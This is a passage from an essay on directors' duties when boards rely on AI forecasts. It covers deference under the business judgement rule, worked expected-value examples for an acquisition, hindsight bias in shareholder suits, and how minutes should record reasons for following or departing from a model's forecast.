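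Montagnani and Passador compare AI systems with human advisers. In a 2011 case about the sale of Del Monte, a food company, a Delaware court faulted directors for relying on financial advisers with a conflict of interest without questioning them properly. They expect courts to demand similar diligence over AI, especially when the supplier's commercial interests differ from the company's. They do not want new duties or a weaker business judgement rule. They also suggest that the EU AI Act's requirements for documentation and human oversight could influence what courts regard as careful, although the Act does not regulate boards directly.

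It can be hard to tell whether a forecast has informed the directors' judgement or replaced it. Suppose a board accepts a 70% forecast for the £200 million acquisition without question, then spends two hours discussing what success and failure would be worth to the company. The directors have relied on the model for the prediction but made the value judgement themselves. A court might call this abdication if it looked only at the prediction, but it might find that the directors had done their job if it considered the whole decision.

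A sceptic could also object that courts already defer to reasoning that nobody can inspect. An experienced director may oppose a deal because it feels wrong, without being able to say why. If her instinct deserves deference, it seems odd to demand more of a board that relied on a model with a good record. Montagnani and Passador would answer that the director is accountable for her decision and the model is not. That is a reason to hold directors accountable for how they use the model, but it does not show that their instincts are better than its forecasts.

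### When ignoring a forecast is careless

A board could also be careless by refusing to look at a good forecast. Montagnani and Passador accept that, as AI becomes standard in risk analysis and compliance, failing to use it may breach a director's duty.

The cost of ignoring a forecast depends on how accurate it is. Suppose directors give the £200 million acquisition a 60% chance of success. Success would leave them £100 million better off and failure £120 million worse off, so buying has an expected profit of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = £12 million. They could also consult a model that correctly identifies 75% of successful deals and 75% of failures. If they buy only when its forecast is favourable, the expected profit is

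0.6 × 0.75 × 100 − 0.4 × 0.25 × 120 = 45 − 12 = £33 million.

The forecast is therefore worth £21 million to the company, and refusing to spend a few thousand pounds on it would be hard to defend. But if the model were right less than 55.6% of the time on each kind of deal, even an unfavourable forecast would not justify rejecting this deal, so the board would lose nothing by ignoring the model. Directors who decline to use a model because it has no proven record are not being careless.

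A duty to consider a reliable forecast is also different from a duty to follow it. Directors who read an unfavourable forecast but buy the target anyway, because it has just signed a large contract that was not included in the model, have used their judgement. They are closer to the directors of Trans Union if they never ask for a forecast that management already has.

Courts would need to guard against hindsight, because they mostly see deals that failed. If ten forecasting tools were available before a failed deal, and each was no better than an independent coin toss, the chance that at least one gave a warning would be 1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 99.9%. Shareholders could therefore almost always find a forecast that the board had ignored. Shareholders should have to show that the forecast had a good record before the decision and that the directors could reasonably have been expected to consult it.

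The legal risks could also push directors to defer to forecasts. If ignoring a forecast can lead to a lawsuit and following one rarely does, a director is safest following it even when she has good reason to disagree. The business judgement rule prevents this only if it protects a reasoned decision to depart from a forecast as fully as one to follow it.

### What the minutes should record

A court usually learns how a board decided from its papers and minutes. Montagnani and Passador suggest that boards keep traceable records of their deliberations and have a procedure for unusual algorithmic outputs. They also warn that directors who don't document their disagreement with an algorithm's recommendations may appear to have simply relied on it.

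Like a log of overrides, minutes should give reasons for following a forecast as well as for departing from it. For the acquisition, a weak entry would be: "The board noted the forecast and approved the purchase." A better one might read:

"The finance chief presented a forecast from the March version of the model, which gave the purchase a 70% chance of success. A director asked whether the forecast reflected the expected loss of the largest customer, and it did not. After discussion, the board put the chance at 60%, which gives an expected value of £212 million, and approved the purchase at £200 million. One director voted against it because she thought the loss of the customer would be more damaging than the 60% estimate assumed."

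The better entry identifies the version of the model, the fact the model left out, how that fact affected the estimate and the reason for the dissent. It shows that the forecast informed the decision without determining it. It also gives the board something to check later, such as whether the customer left. The entry does not need to quote every speaker, and doing so could discourage directors from raising half-formed doubts.

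Boards should also keep the documents behind the minutes, including the forecast as the directors saw it, its main inputs and any estimates they wrote down beforehand. An estimate dated before the meeting is harder to invent than a reason recorded in the minutes. People write minutes after the decision, often with a possible lawsuit in mind, and the minutes can make a hurried discussion look thorough. Many directors in OnBoard's survey used AI for minutes, which adds to this risk because a language model could easily supply a sensible reason that nobody gave at the meeting.

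For SKAI, the fund would need to keep more than a list of votes. Its records would have to include each opinion as it stood before the meeting, the documents staff had given the system, when members received the opinion and who submitted the vote. If members changed a proposal after reading an opinion, the minutes should record which part of the opinion persuaded them.
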